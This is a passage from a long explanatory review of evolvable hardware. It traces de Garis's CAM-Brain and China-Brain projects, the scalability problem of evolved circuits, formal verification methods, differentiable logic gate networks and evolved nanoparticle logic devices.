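De Garis and colleagues wrote their report before the machine was ready, so all the modules evolved in software simulations. They began with XOR, reasoning that failure would cast doubt on the whole approach. Two inputs each sent a steady stream of 1s or 0s for 64 ticks in each of the four combinations, and a module earned a point for every correct output bit. After about 20 generations with a population of only 15, the best module scored 240 out of 256. It lost 15 points because the signals took seven or eight ticks to reach the output, and one point because of a stray spike. The task was easier than it sounds. Every dendrite cell already computes XOR, so a module may have needed little more than a way to bring the two signals together on one dendrite.

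The group next evolved a timer, which had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros while its inputs fired constantly. A module with about 150 neurons got every bit right after about 150 generations, and packing the neurons more densely cut this to about 50. A harder timer, with five blocks of output over 110 ticks, reached 95.7% of the maximum score in about 100 generations, with six bits wrong. The group had weighted that score by hand, from 12 points per correct bit in the first block down to 1 in the last, to encourage evolution to get the early output right first. If many modules needed this sort of adjustment, half an hour per module would not be enough.

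Other modules had to respond differently to two inputs. One had a switch that suppressed its output, and over 90 ticks it produced 42 more spikes with the switch off than on. Another produced 48 more spikes for a square wave that repeated every 6 ticks than for one repeating every 10. This second module resembles Thompson's tone discriminator, except that the simulated module had a clock.

The group attached most importance to a line-motion detector. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in a cat's visual system that respond to lines of light at particular angles and speeds, as part of the work that won them a Nobel Prize. In the simulation, a row of 12 active inputs moved down a 12 × 12 grid. The module had to fire more for this pattern than for 12 inputs picked at random at every tick, and the best module produced 35 more spikes.

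Random dots are a weak comparison because a module could pass by telling an orderly pattern from a scattered one, without detecting motion. De Garis and colleagues report no test with a line that stood still, moved in another direction or lay at another angle, so their result doesn't show that the module did what the cat's cells do.

*Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) report results from the machine itself. Both report that a run with 100 candidates and 100 generations took a few seconds. Both treat the multi-module brain as a future project and warn that individual modules must evolve well enough before anyone can build it.

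### The robot kitten

The brain was meant to control Robokoneko, whose name combines the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. De Garis and colleagues said they chose a cute, life-sized kitten to attract press coverage, which would help maintain their funding. They also wanted a demonstration that people without a doctorate could appreciate. The kitten was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera and microphones. The brain would stay in the laboratory and control it by radio.

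Evolving the kitten's movements on a real robot was not feasible, because the 60,000 trials for one module would take a week at ten seconds each. The group turned to a commercial program that simulates moving machinery, and so gave up the hardware speed that was the point of the project. McLennan reports that even the simulated kitten ran too slowly on an ordinary PC. The researchers replaced it with a simpler model made of blocks and wrote approximate starting values into the first generation by hand. This block kitten learned to walk, veer left, bow, stretch and do a version of the breaststroke.

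In March 1999 the group had not yet built the real robot kitten, and did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it until simulations had shown that evolving its movements was practical. After the machine came into use, De Garis and Korkin wrote that they expected to have the kitten running around the laboratory in about two years. The project ended before then, and no evolved brain ever controlled a robot kitten.

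### How the project ended

In *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, Leitl (1997) forwarded a project update in which the machine was expected by the summer of 1997. ATR received the first one in 1999, and researchers began using it that December. In another message, *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, de Garis predicted that further machines would cost about $70,000 each. He and Korkin had bought their chips before Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series, but any successor would need different ones.

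In February 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought its own machine for half a million dollars. A former insider's recollection, *starlab singularity and nuclear armageddon* (2023), mentions a European Union grant of one million euros that helped support it.

The machine arrived that summer at a building without adequate air-conditioning, and switching it on often cut the power, according to a statement by de Garis that the writer Damien Broderick posted to a mailing list in Broderick (2002), *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. By de Garis's account, it worked properly after Starlab moved to larger premises. He believed that the head of the laboratory had by then concluded it was a dud. Starlab had not paid for the machine in full, and its designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001 without paying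 the rest. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month in all, and he called the sight of it evolving modules in seconds "breath taking".

This is one man's account of a quarrel, written while he was still bitter. A short profile of Korkin's company, *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, describes him demonstrating a machine in Boulder. The *Guinness Book of World Records* for 2001 had named it the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons, close to its capacity. Korkin called it "an open-ended research tool".

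### Bad luck or a failed method?

The work in Brussels stopped because of the power cuts, the unpaid bill and the bankruptcy, which had nothing to do with whether evolved modules can form a brain. These problems only partly explain why there was no brain by then. De Garis counted four machines: one in Japan, two in Europe and one that the designer kept. The one in Japan had been in use for a year and a half when Starlab failed. A first attempt at joining modules didn't need any of these machines. The group's report suggests starting with systems of about a dozen modules, such as one for recognising capital letters. Even at 69 minutes a module, the older MIT computer could have evolved a dozen in about 14 hours.

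The unsolved technical problem was evolvability. De Garis and colleagues admitted before the machine was finished that modules did not always evolve as well as they wanted. They suspected that the cause was the one-bit signals, which they had adopted only to fit the model onto the chips. De Garis remembered his doctoral networks, which used 8- to 10-bit signals, as far more evolvable, though they had limits too. The group was still investigating how well single modules evolved when it had the bad luck to run out of money. The results up to that point gave little reason to expect a working brain.

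De Garis blamed people and money, and in 2002 he insisted that the basic idea remained valid, but his new group at Utah State University had stopped talking about evolving networks. He now expected quantum computers to score every possible genotype at once, which would make evolutionary search unnecessary. But reading out a quantum computation reveals only one outcome, not all those scores.

De Garis later returned to evolution with cheaper equipment. *Artificial Brains* (de Garis, 2008) describes evolving modules on a commercial FPGA board and running them on an ordinary PC. The same year he began the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, with 10.5 million yuan, about 20 people and four years to build a brain of 10,000 to 50,000 modules. The project tried the approach again without the discontinued chips or the dispute over the machine.

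The first results were again single modules. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months, describes a new neural model, Parcone, which takes camera images as its input. An image of 60 × 60 pixels in three colours gives 10,800 input values. Connecting every neuron to every other would take more than a hundred million connections, so Parcone uses only some of them. Evolution adds and removes connections as well as changing their weights.

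For one test, the researchers photographed six people from five angles each. They evolved a detector for one person using three of that person's photographs, and three photographs of each of two other people as counterexamples. The detector then responded strongly to the person's remaining photographs, of which there were only two, and the researchers concluded that it "generalized well". In a broader test, a shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes about as often.

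The robot this time was a NAO, a walking humanoid that cost about $20,000. The team used the manufacturer's software to control its 25 motors instead of evolving that control. Evolved modules would recognise things and help to choose among actions. This was a sensible division of labour, but it gave up de Garis's original task, the evolution of movement.

The team also tested how large a brain a PC could run. They filled it with dummy modules of about 1,000 connections each and found that it could update tens of thousands of them 25 times a second. A face detector that used all 10,800 input values would need at least 10,800 connections, so the PC could run far fewer of those. In October 2008 the team had not yet put Parcone onto FPGAs and were about to write the software for joining modules. They planned a first "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules.

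The plan was to reach tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011 and to make a casual observer feel that the robot "has a brain behind it", the same standard de Garis had set for the kitten. De Garis retired in late 2010. In the project's final year, *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still described a plan to build the brain, and no demonstration of a finished brain followed.

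## Why did evolved circuits stay small?

Other researchers, like de Garis, got little further than single modules. Vasicek (2018) reports in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming* that the most complex digital circuits evolved directly from logic gates in the field's first two decades had tens of gates and around 20 inputs, while a circuit that industry considers complex has at least a hundred inputs and thousands of gates. Researchers call this the scalability problem. Evolution solves a small version of a task, then fails on a larger one or needs far more effort than the increase in size would suggest. The problem has several causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

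### Longer strings and bigger tests

If a genotype lists every part of a circuit, a bigger circuit needs a longer string. Each cell in Thompson's tone discriminator took 18 bits, so one extra cell would have multiplied the number of possible strings by 262,144. Glette (2008), in *Design and Implementation of Scalable Online Evolvable Hardware Pattern Recognition Systems*, regards this growth as the central problem. But the number of possible strings doesn't determine how hard the search is, because the number of working strings may grow too. Vasicek points out that researchers know very little about how working circuits are distributed among those that don't work.

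Testing also takes longer as circuits gain inputs. A digital circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, and a fitness function that counts correct outputs has to try them all. A multiplier for two 4-bit numbers has 8 inputs and 256 cases, while a 16-bit multiplier has 32 inputs and about 4.3 billion cases. At a million cases a second, testing one 16-bit candidate would take 72 minutes, and testing 250,000 candidates, as many as Thompson did, would take 34 years. An ordinary processor can work on 64 cases at once, but each extra input doubles the number of cases, so six more inputs cancel that speedup. Miller and Thomson's multipliers showed that the experimenter can't skip cases, and Vasicek warns that omitting even one will probably spoil the circuit.

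Moving from a 4-bit to a 5-bit multiplier increases both the number of test cases per candidate and the number of candidates evolution must try. The larger circuit has four times as many cases and about twice as many gates, and Vasicek reports that evolution needs more than 170 times as many candidates to find it. The total number of cases to run therefore rises at least 680-fold, mostly because the search is harder. Researchers ran the tests on FPGAs, graphics chips and faster processors, but this did not substantially improve how the method scaled. Glette put the practical limit for directly evolved multipliers at 4 bits.

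### Slow tests and closed chips

Testing on a physical chip is also slow. Thompson needed five seconds per candidate because the tones had to be played to the circuit. Experimenters can run a simulation on a thousand computers at once, but they can't simply divide a population among chips. Nominally identical chips differ enough to change a circuit's score, so a candidate might win because it was tested on a better chip. Thompson's five-chip rig avoided this problem by testing every candidate on every chip, which saved no time.

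When Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series, researchers also lost the chips that had made these experiments convenient. Most later FPGAs had secret bitstream formats and no protection against harmful bitstreams. The manufacturer's software could still turn a circuit description into a bitstream, but it was too slow to run for every candidate.

Glette describes several ways round this. Some researchers worked out just enough of a format to rewrite the lookup tables, which set what each cell computes. Others designed their own reconfigurable chips. A third group built a "virtual" reconfigurable circuit on top of an ordinary FPGA. This circuit is a grid of components with switches that select their functions and connections, and evolution sets the switches without changing the bitstream. This method is fast and works on many kinds of chip, but it wastes silicon because every option that evolution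 might choose must be built in from the start. It also limits evolution to parts that a digital designer has supplied, which rules out circuits like Thompson's.

### When most of the answer earns nothing

A search also needs small improvements to follow, and some simple problems offer none. Vasicek's example is a 30-input parity circuit, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. An engineer can build it from 29 XOR gates, but evolution got stuck and never found it, even with XOR gates available.

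A circuit with three inputs, a, b and c, is enough to show why. One that always outputs 0 is right in four of the eight cases. One that computes a XOR b has half of the correct design, but it is also right in only four cases, those where c is 0. Likewise, a 30-input circuit with 28 of its 29 gates in place scores no better than one that ignores its inputs. Some imperfect circuits score higher, but a nearly perfect one needs more gates than the perfect one, so mutation is very unlikely to produce it.

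One possible remedy is to ban XOR gates. Vasicek advises against this because evolution is unusually good at using XOR gates efficiently, and much of its advantage over conventional design software comes from them. He would rather give circuits extra credit for another property, such as the number of inputs they use.

Analogue circuits may be easier to evolve because their behaviour tends to change more smoothly as their parts change. Vasicek credits John Koza, a pioneer of evolving computer programs, with producing tens of analogue circuits that could compete with human designs.

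Neutral mutations, which leave a circuit's score unchanged, can help evolution continue when no single mutation would raise the score. In Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller introduced in 2000, the genotype is a list of gates that gives each gate's function and the inputs or earlier gates that feed it. Some gates don't lead to any output, so mutations can rearrange them without affecting the circuit. A later mutation may then connect them as a useful group. This works only if a child can replace a parent that has the same score.

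Unused gates help evolution build small circuits from scratch. They didn't make the parity search succeed, because the circuits kept using only a few gates when nothing rewarded larger ones. Vasicek was also surprised to find that neutral mutations gave no advantage in improving large circuits that already worked.

### Larger blocks and smaller tasks

Another way to shorten the genotype is to evolve circuits from larger parts, such as adders, multipliers or operations on whole pixels, instead of single gates. One of the most complex results was an image filter with 25 inputs that removes random specks. Engineers would need more than 1,500 two-input gates to build it, but evolution did not have to arrange them one by one. However, a person must choose suitable parts. Some researchers had software pick out pieces of evolved circuits and reuse them as parts, though Glette notes that these experiments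 ran in simulation.

Splitting the task also makes each search smaller. De Garis relied on this, and other researchers used it to evolve multipliers with too many inputs to evolve directly. A person or program has to find a good place to divide the task and a way to score each piece. Pattern recognition divides easily because each category can have its own detector. Glette combined larger parts with separately evolved detectors in a system that sorted face images into 40 categories with 96.25% accuracy in simulation. His sonar classifier, with 480 input bits, reached 91.4%, better than a simple neural network.

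These classifiers had far more inputs than any evolved multiplier, but they didn't have to classify every possible input correctly. A digit recogniser that is right 60% of the time, like the one Norman-Tenazas and colleagues evolved, is a useful step, but an equally accurate multiplier is of little use for exact arithmetic.

### Growing a circuit

From his 1991 paper on artificial embryos onwards, de Garis hoped for a more radical remedy. He wanted to grow complicated machines from compact instructions, as an embryo grows from a single cell. *Shrinking the Genotype*, a project page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), attributes the scalability problem to genotypes that must spell out all the logic and wiring. In a paper of the same name, Haddow, Tufte and van Remortel (2001) tried to introduce biological development through L-systems, sets of rules that repeatedly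 replace each symbol with other symbols.

Growing a circuit from rules can make its genotype much shorter. If a rule turns each cell into two identical cells, ten rounds turn one cell into 1,024, and the genotype needs only the rule and the number of rounds. This kind of encoding suits circuits with repeated patterns. Glette cites work on growing multipliers and sorting networks (circuits that put numbers in order) of any size. De Garis's CoDi model had long genotypes, so it gained little of this benefit.

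A short genotype can describe only a small fraction of all large circuits. A string of 1,000 bits can specify at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so growing circuits from rules helps only if the rules happen to favour good ones. A mutation in one rule may also alter every part of the circuit that the rule builds, and such large changes can make gradual improvement harder. Glette wrote that developmental methods had produced few useful circuits by 2008.

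Growing a circuit also does not shorten its final test. A 16-bit multiplier grown from a ten-line program has the same 4.3 billion input combinations as one specified gate by gate. A grown brain would likewise need its behaviour tested, and testing a behaviour that takes an hour to appear would take an hour.

### The field reviews itself

In 1999, Xin Yao and Tetsuya Higuchi reviewed the young field in *Promises and Challenges of Evolvable Hardware*. Haddow and Tyrrell revisited those promises in *Challenges of evolvable hardware* (2011). They concluded that evolvable hardware was solving problems no larger or more complex than those evolutionary computing had handled 15 years earlier, and that its circuits seldom competed with conventional designs. They later revised the article for *Inspired by Nature*, a collection edited by Stepney and Adamatzky, changing the figure to 20 years but keeping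 the same conclusion.

Haddow and Tyrrell's revised chapter in Stepney and Adamatzky's collection severely criticises supposed solutions for evolving larger circuits. It calls evolving an adder with one more bit than before "simply iteration", especially when engineers can already design such adders. In their view, a real solution would produce complex functions without a matching increase in components, design time or computing. Koza's analogue circuits don't meet that standard, because he used clusters of computers to find them. Haddow and Tyrrell also blame academic incentives, since small experiments lead to publications more reliably than ambitious ones, and say that industry has grown tired of "toy problems".

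### Proof instead of testing

Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, offered a more hopeful answer. In *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, they removed the need to test every input.

They started with a working circuit from conventional design software and used evolution to reduce its number of gates. To check a candidate, they fed it and the original circuit the same inputs, then joined each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate. A 1 from any of these gates would mean the two circuits disagreed.

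The method then turned the combined circuit into a logical formula. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, for example, became three conditions: (not y or a), (not y or b), and (y or not a or not b). A program called a SAT solver then looked for values that would satisfy all the conditions and make at least one XOR gate output 1. If it found some, the candidate was wrong and evolution discarded it. If it proved that none existed, the candidate was correct for every input, and its score was its number of gates.

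Vasicek and Sekanina timed this method on parity circuits, against an accelerated version of full testing that stopped at the first error:

| Inputs | Full testing, per candidate | Formal check, per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 20 | 5.2 ms | 0.78 ms |
| 24 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | about 57 seconds (extrapolated) | 1.3 ms |

Formal checking was slower for small circuits but hardly slowed down as the number of inputs grew. The researchers saved more time by checking only the outputs that a mutation could have affected. But the method isn't fast for every circuit. Multipliers, a popular benchmark in the field, are notoriously hard for SAT solvers.

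In 12 hours, evolution cut a circuit with 45 inputs from 1,408 gates to 990, one with 39 inputs from 235 to 98, and one with 128 inputs from 500 to 394. Vasicek and Sekanina report an average reduction of 37.8%, although their listed results for these 11 standard test circuits average about 33%. Rerunning the conventional software on its own output soon stopped producing improvements.

Vasicek later added a quick simulation to catch faulty candidates before the formal check, and tried the method on 100 practical circuits. The largest, a controller for an audio chip, had 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs. Fifteen-minute runs removed an average of 34% of the gates. The genotypes listed every gate, so for this kind of work long genotypes were not the barrier that many researchers had supposed.

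The search still spent around 99.5% of its time on circuits that didn't work, producing about 180 candidates on average for each acceptable one. Vasicek recommends replacing blind mutations with changes informed by knowledge of circuits. He also concedes that industry cares about speed and power consumption as well as the number of gates, and that conventional software is faster and more predictable.

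### Improving a circuit and inventing one

Critics objected that the Brno method needed a working circuit to start from. Vasicek replied that engineers normally have one, because conventional software also starts from a description of a circuit that works. That is a good defence of the method as an engineering tool, but it doesn't help de Garis, because he had no working artificial brain to start from.

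The formal check also gives only a pass or a fail. That is enough to test whether a smaller child of a working parent circuit still works. But in a population of random circuits, every candidate would fail, and the check would not show which were closer to working.

To evolve circuits from scratch, Vasicek and Sekanina therefore needed a way to count errors without trying every input. They used binary decision diagrams, which represent a circuit's function as a network of yes-or-no choices about its inputs. For many functions the network is small, and a program can use it to count the input combinations on which two circuits disagree. The count took a few milliseconds even for circuits with more than 40 inputs.

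Vasicek reports that evolution, starting from random points, found 12 of 16 circuits that were beyond the reach of standard methods, taking at most three hours. The evolved circuits averaged 48.7% fewer gates than those produced by conventional software. They were real inventions and went well beyond the field's old limit of about 20 inputs, but the largest had only about 155 gates, roughly a hundredth as many as the audio controller.

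One of the four failures was a 23-input circuit called cordic. Evolution found a 28-input circuit with more gates, so neither the number of inputs nor the number of gates explains the failure, and Vasicek leaves the cause open. In the earlier experiments, evolution had reduced a working 67-gate version of cordic to 32 gates, but it couldn't find a working version from scratch.

### Where evolved hardware proved useful

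Some of the field's practical successes avoided large searches. One concerned the clock signal on a chip, which should reach different parts of a circuit at the right moments. Small manufacturing differences upset the timing by an amount nobody knows until the chip is made. These differences make it hard to evolve a portable circuit, but here they were the reason to use evolution. Japanese researchers put adjustable delays on the chip and let a genetic algorithm set them. Haddow and Tyrrell's chapter in Stepney and Adamatzky's book reports a 25% increase in clock frequency, and in some cases the chip could run on less than half its usual supply voltage.

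The same chapter describes a NASA antenna, launched in March 2006, that looks like a bent paper clip. Its genotype was a small program with instructions to extend a wire, turn it or start a branch, so it resembled a developmental encoding. A simulator scored the shapes, and the finished antenna exceeded its requirements. In another NASA experiment, researchers disabled two cells of an evolved circuit that converted 4-bit numbers into voltages. Evolution restored the circuit's function in 30 generations by rearranging the remaining cells.

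Approximate computing allows circuits to make small errors so that they can use less power or space. For example, a multiplier for two 2-bit numbers needs four output bits only for 3 × 3 = 9, since every other product fits in three. If the circuit gives 7 instead of 9, it can drop an output and still be right in 15 of its 16 cases. An error of 2 may not matter in one pixel of an image, but it would in a bank balance.

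Evolution suits this work because it works by improving circuits that are only partly right. The designer still has to keep the average or worst-case error within bounds, but there is no single correct circuit to find. In 2018 Vasicek wrote that hardware engineers seemed willing to accept evolutionary methods in approximate computing, since their conventional tools were not made to design circuits that give wrong answers on purpose.

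## Do newer ways of shaping circuits do better than breeding them?

Newer methods usually do better than evolution. Vasicek's searches spent nearly all their time on circuits that didn't work, because the mutations were random. Gradient training, the method behind modern neural networks, calculates a useful change for every part of a system at once. Since 2022 researchers have used it to make logic networks with millions of gates, far more than anyone has evolved from scratch. Evolution is still useful where nobody can calculate those changes, and language models have recently become a better source of mutations for it.

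### One score, or a slope for every part

Suppose a circuit's behaviour depends on a thousand adjustable numbers. A fitness test gives a single figure for the whole circuit, the error, which measures how far its output is from the target. To learn which way to adjust each number from such tests, an experimenter would have to change the numbers slightly, one at a time, which takes a thousand more tests.

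Gradient training runs the circuit once and then works backwards from the error. If a small rise in the output raises the error by three times as much, and a small rise in some inner signal raises the output by half as much, then a small rise in the inner signal raises the error by one and a half times as much. Multiplying these ratios, or slopes, layer by layer gives a slope for all thousand numbers, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Training then changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

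An ordinary logic gate has no slopes. Its signals jump between 0 and 1, and there is nothing halfway between an AND gate and an XOR gate. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, removed both obstacles. They let each signal take any value from 0 to 1 and treated it as the probability that the signal is 1. For independent inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. With whole inputs these formulas give the usual answers (for two 1s, XOR is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0), and they change smoothly in between. The other 14 two-input functions have similar formulas. During training each gate computes all sixteen and outputs their weighted average:

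output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

The formula pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / [exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₆)] turns the adjustable numbers w₁ to w₁₆ into weights that are positive and add up to 1. When training ends, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary digital circuit.

For example, a single gate that has to learn XOR might start as an equal mix of all sixteen functions. For any pair of inputs, eight of the functions output 1 and eight output 0, so the gate outputs 0.5. If the error is the sum of the squared differences between the gate's outputs and the four right answers, the slope for each function's w is (2 − m)/16, where m is the number of cases that function gets right. XOR gets all four right, so it has the steepest downhill slope, −1/8, and its w grows fastest. OR gets three right, so its w grows half as fast, while AND gets only one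 right, so its w shrinks.

For one gate this is hardly necessary, since sixteen tests would find the answer. But a network of 384,000 gates has over six million of these numbers, and a single backward pass gives the slope for each one.

### From digits to photographs

Petersen and colleagues connected their gates with fixed, random wiring and trained only the gates' functions. They tested the networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The networks did well on the digits. Reducing each gate to one function at the end of training lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and one processor core could classify more than a million digits a second. The networks did poorly on the photographs, partly because the random wiring did not reflect which pixels are next to each other.

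In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) applied the same small trees of logic gates across the whole image, so that they could detect a feature wherever it appeared. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) also trained the wiring. Each gate input starts as a weighted mix of possible connections and ends as the single connection with the largest weight.

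Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, got the best results by training a conventional neural network and converting it to logic, rather than training logic from scratch. They replaced the network's layers one by one with trees of four-input lookup tables, training each new layer to imitate the one it replaced. They also copied the wiring from the conventional network. In one version, random wiring performed 15.6 percentage points worse.

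| Network | Task | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | Digits | 98.47% | 384,000 gates |
| Mommen and colleagues, 2026 | Digits | 98.45% | 8,000 gates |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | Photographs | 62.14% | 5.12 million gates |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | Photographs | 86.29% | 61 million gates |
| Fojcik and colleagues, 2026 | Photographs | 95.66% | 12.8 million lookup tables |

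A much smaller network from Fojcik and colleagues fits on an FPGA, where it gets 90% of the photographs right and processes 189,000 images a second.

The evolved digit recogniser that Norman-Tenazas and colleagues built scored far lower, but it was too small, and its images too heavily reduced, for a fair comparison. An evolved network that Petersen and colleagues listed for comparison with their own in 2022 is a better match. It reached 94.2% on the digits with 1,849 connections, though it was built from mathematical functions such as sines and steps, not logic gates. Evolution can therefore get a respectable score with a small network, but it falls behind as networks grow, and Petersen and colleagues judged it infeasible for training large ones.

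Gradients can also be zero or too small to be useful. A gate that starts as an equal mix outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, so nothing earlier in the circuit can affect the error, and every earlier slope is zero. Random starting weights avoid exact zeros, but the slopes can still shrink from layer to layer. In the 2024 paper, Petersen and colleagues found that the slope shrank at each gate to between a tenth and a fifth of its previous size. After ten layers, at most about a ten-millionth of it would remain. To counter this, they started each gate with about 90% of its weight on passing one input through unchanged.

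That helped, but Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, found that adding layers still reduced accuracy. They blamed the sixteen weights used to describe each gate, and replaced them with a description a quarter of the size that trained in 8.5 times fewer steps. Fojcik and colleagues instead built networks that carry a running total of several bits from layer to layer, with each layer adding a correction. When they added such totals to an eight-layer logic network of an older design, its accuracy at recognising digits rose from 61.6% to 97.8%.

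De Garis suspected that one-bit signals were limiting the CAM-Brain modules, and these experiments partly support him. In one converted network, three-bit totals worked as well as full precision, while one-bit totals lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points. However, one-bit shortcuts between layers also restored most of the eight-layer network's accuracy, so wider signals were only part of the solution.

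### The same small circuit in every cell

De Garis also wanted to grow large structures from compact instructions. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) used gradient training to find such instructions. Its model was a cellular automaton, like CoDi, but every cell computed its next state with a copy of the same trainable logic circuit.

The researchers began with Conway's Game of Life, an automaton in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A 3 × 3 patch has 512 possible patterns, so they could train on all of them. The circuit learned the rules perfectly. It used 336 of its 3,199 gates, not counting those that only passed a signal along.

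The next task provided less feedback for training, because the error measured only the final picture. Cells started in random states and had 20 steps to form a 16 × 16 checkerboard, so training had to work back through all 20 steps to determine how to change the rule. The resulting rule used 22 active gates, but five were enough after the researchers removed those with no route to the output. Without being trained to do either, the five-gate rule also filled a grid four times as wide and repaired the pattern after the researchers switched a block of cells off and on again.

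Less regular pictures needed bigger circuits. Growing the outline of a lizard on a 20 × 20 grid took 577 active gates, and a grid of coloured stripes took 465. Miotti and colleagues also report that training was numerically unstable and needed a lot of manual adjustment, and they expect these problems to make larger tasks difficult. Even so, they obtained a working growth rule by scoring the finished pattern, which the developmental methods of the 2000s seldom did for useful circuits.

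### A trained repairer

Repair was one of the more attractive uses of evolution, as NASA's damaged converter showed, but each new fault requires a new search. To avoid repeating the search, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, trained a neural network to repair circuits. Once trained, it could fix a circuit without any evolution or gradient calculation.

A copy of the same small network runs at every gate. It reads the gate's lookup table and messages from the gates wired to it, then adjusts the table slightly and sends its own messages. Information about an error can travel only one wire per step, so repairs emerge from many local adjustments. The test circuits had 240 four-input gates between 12 inputs and 12 outputs.

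The best results came from repairing circuits that gradient training had already perfected. The researchers scrambled the lookup tables of some gates, as radiation can do to an FPGA in space, and let the network repair them. The network had trained on damage to 40 gates at a time, but it restored more than 99.99% of the output bits even when the damage was up to five times as large. This took 26 steps, compared with 300 for fresh gradient training. The network usually found a different circuit that did the same job rather than restoring the original tables.

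Permanent faults were harder because the repairer had to route the logic around dead gates. After the researchers destroyed 10% of the gates at once, accuracy settled at about 97%, which was less than gradient training recovered.

The network had a more basic weakness in building arithmetic circuits from scratch. Its circuits got 100% of output bits right when reversing the order of 12 bits, but 96% when adding two 6-bit numbers and 84% when multiplying them, so a 12-bit product had about two wrong bits on average. Direct gradient training did no better on these circuits. Evolution had produced exact multipliers for 4-bit numbers, and these results don't suggest that gradients make exact arithmetic easy.

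Barylli and colleagues also tried circuits with random wiring. The repairer learned to reverse bits on wiring it hadn't been trained on but couldn't master arithmetic. It worked on circuits about 1.7 times as wide as those in its training, but not on deeper ones. They describe the work as a proof of principle, since production FPGAs have thousands to millions of lookup tables. They compared the repairer with gradient training and with no repair, but not with evolutionary repair, so how much it would save over the latter is unknown.

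### Shaping materials that nobody designed

All of these methods need formulas for the gates. Evolution needs only a way to apply settings and measure the result, so Thompson could use it even though he had no formula for whatever kept time in his tone discriminator. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands took the extreme case, using devices with no designed circuit inside them.

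Bose, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, started with a random cluster of gold particles. The cluster had up to 100 particles, each 20 nanometres across, with insulating molecules between them, according to Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015). At about 0.3 degrees above absolute zero, electrons hop between the particles one at a time, and a small change in voltage can turn the flow on or off.

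The researchers applied two input signals and six steady control voltages to the cluster. A genetic algorithm used the six voltages as the genotype, adjusting them until the output current matched the desired function. It could turn the same cluster into any two-input logic gate, almost always within 200 generations, or about an hour. Bose and colleagues estimate that a conventional reconfigurable gate of this kind would take about ten transistors.

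The experiment showed that evolution can get logic out of matter with no designed structure. But six voltages make a very short genotype, and four bits of memory would do the gate's job at room temperature. In *Darwin on a Chip*, a University of Twente press release, the researchers called the experiment a "proof of principle" and said that the real value would come from scaling up.

Their colleagues soon built a version that did not need a refrigerator. Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, replaced the gold with boron atoms scattered thinly through silicon. Electrons hop between the boron atoms in much the same way, and evolution produced every two-input gate at up to room temperature. According to the University of Twente's *Brain-like network uses disorder to detect order* (2020), the device was 300 nanometres across,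 held about 100 boron atoms and used about a millionth of a watt.

Chen and colleagues then evolved the device into a set of filters for images. Four neighbouring pixels, each black or white, can form 16 patterns, and each filter had to respond to particular ones. Filtering MNIST digits before classifying them gave substantially better accuracy than applying a simple linear classifier to the original images. The device did only the filtering, which is the first stage of recognition.

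The same laboratory then largely gave up evolution. Its leader, Wilfred van der Wiel, said in Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* that evolving the device was still "quite time-consuming". His team measured the silicon device's output at many different voltage settings and trained a neural network to predict it. Because the network's slopes can be calculated, they could use gradient training to find good voltages for the network and then apply them to the real device. This was about 100 times faster than evolution.

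This is the cleanest comparison available because the device and the laboratory stayed the same. It also depended on the device being simple to model, since the model had to learn how one current depends on seven voltages. Thompson's tone discriminator, which no simulation had reproduced, would be much harder to model. A learned model also has to be trained on measurements from the particular device, because no two devices have their atoms in the same places.

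Some hardware can do the backward pass itself. *Trainable hardware for dynamical computing using error backpropagation through physical media* describes a demonstration with sound waves, in which the same physical system ran the computation and carried the error signals back. This works in media where waves travel equally well in both directions. In a simulated optical version, training tolerated a reasonable amount of noise and didn't need a very precise backward pass.

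Researchers have since used the silicon devices for other tasks, including voice recognition, according to *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*. But physical networks of every kind remain small. Momeni and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review, *Training of physical neural networks*, that no training method had yet been shown to match conventional gradient training on large models.

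### Mutations that know something about circuits

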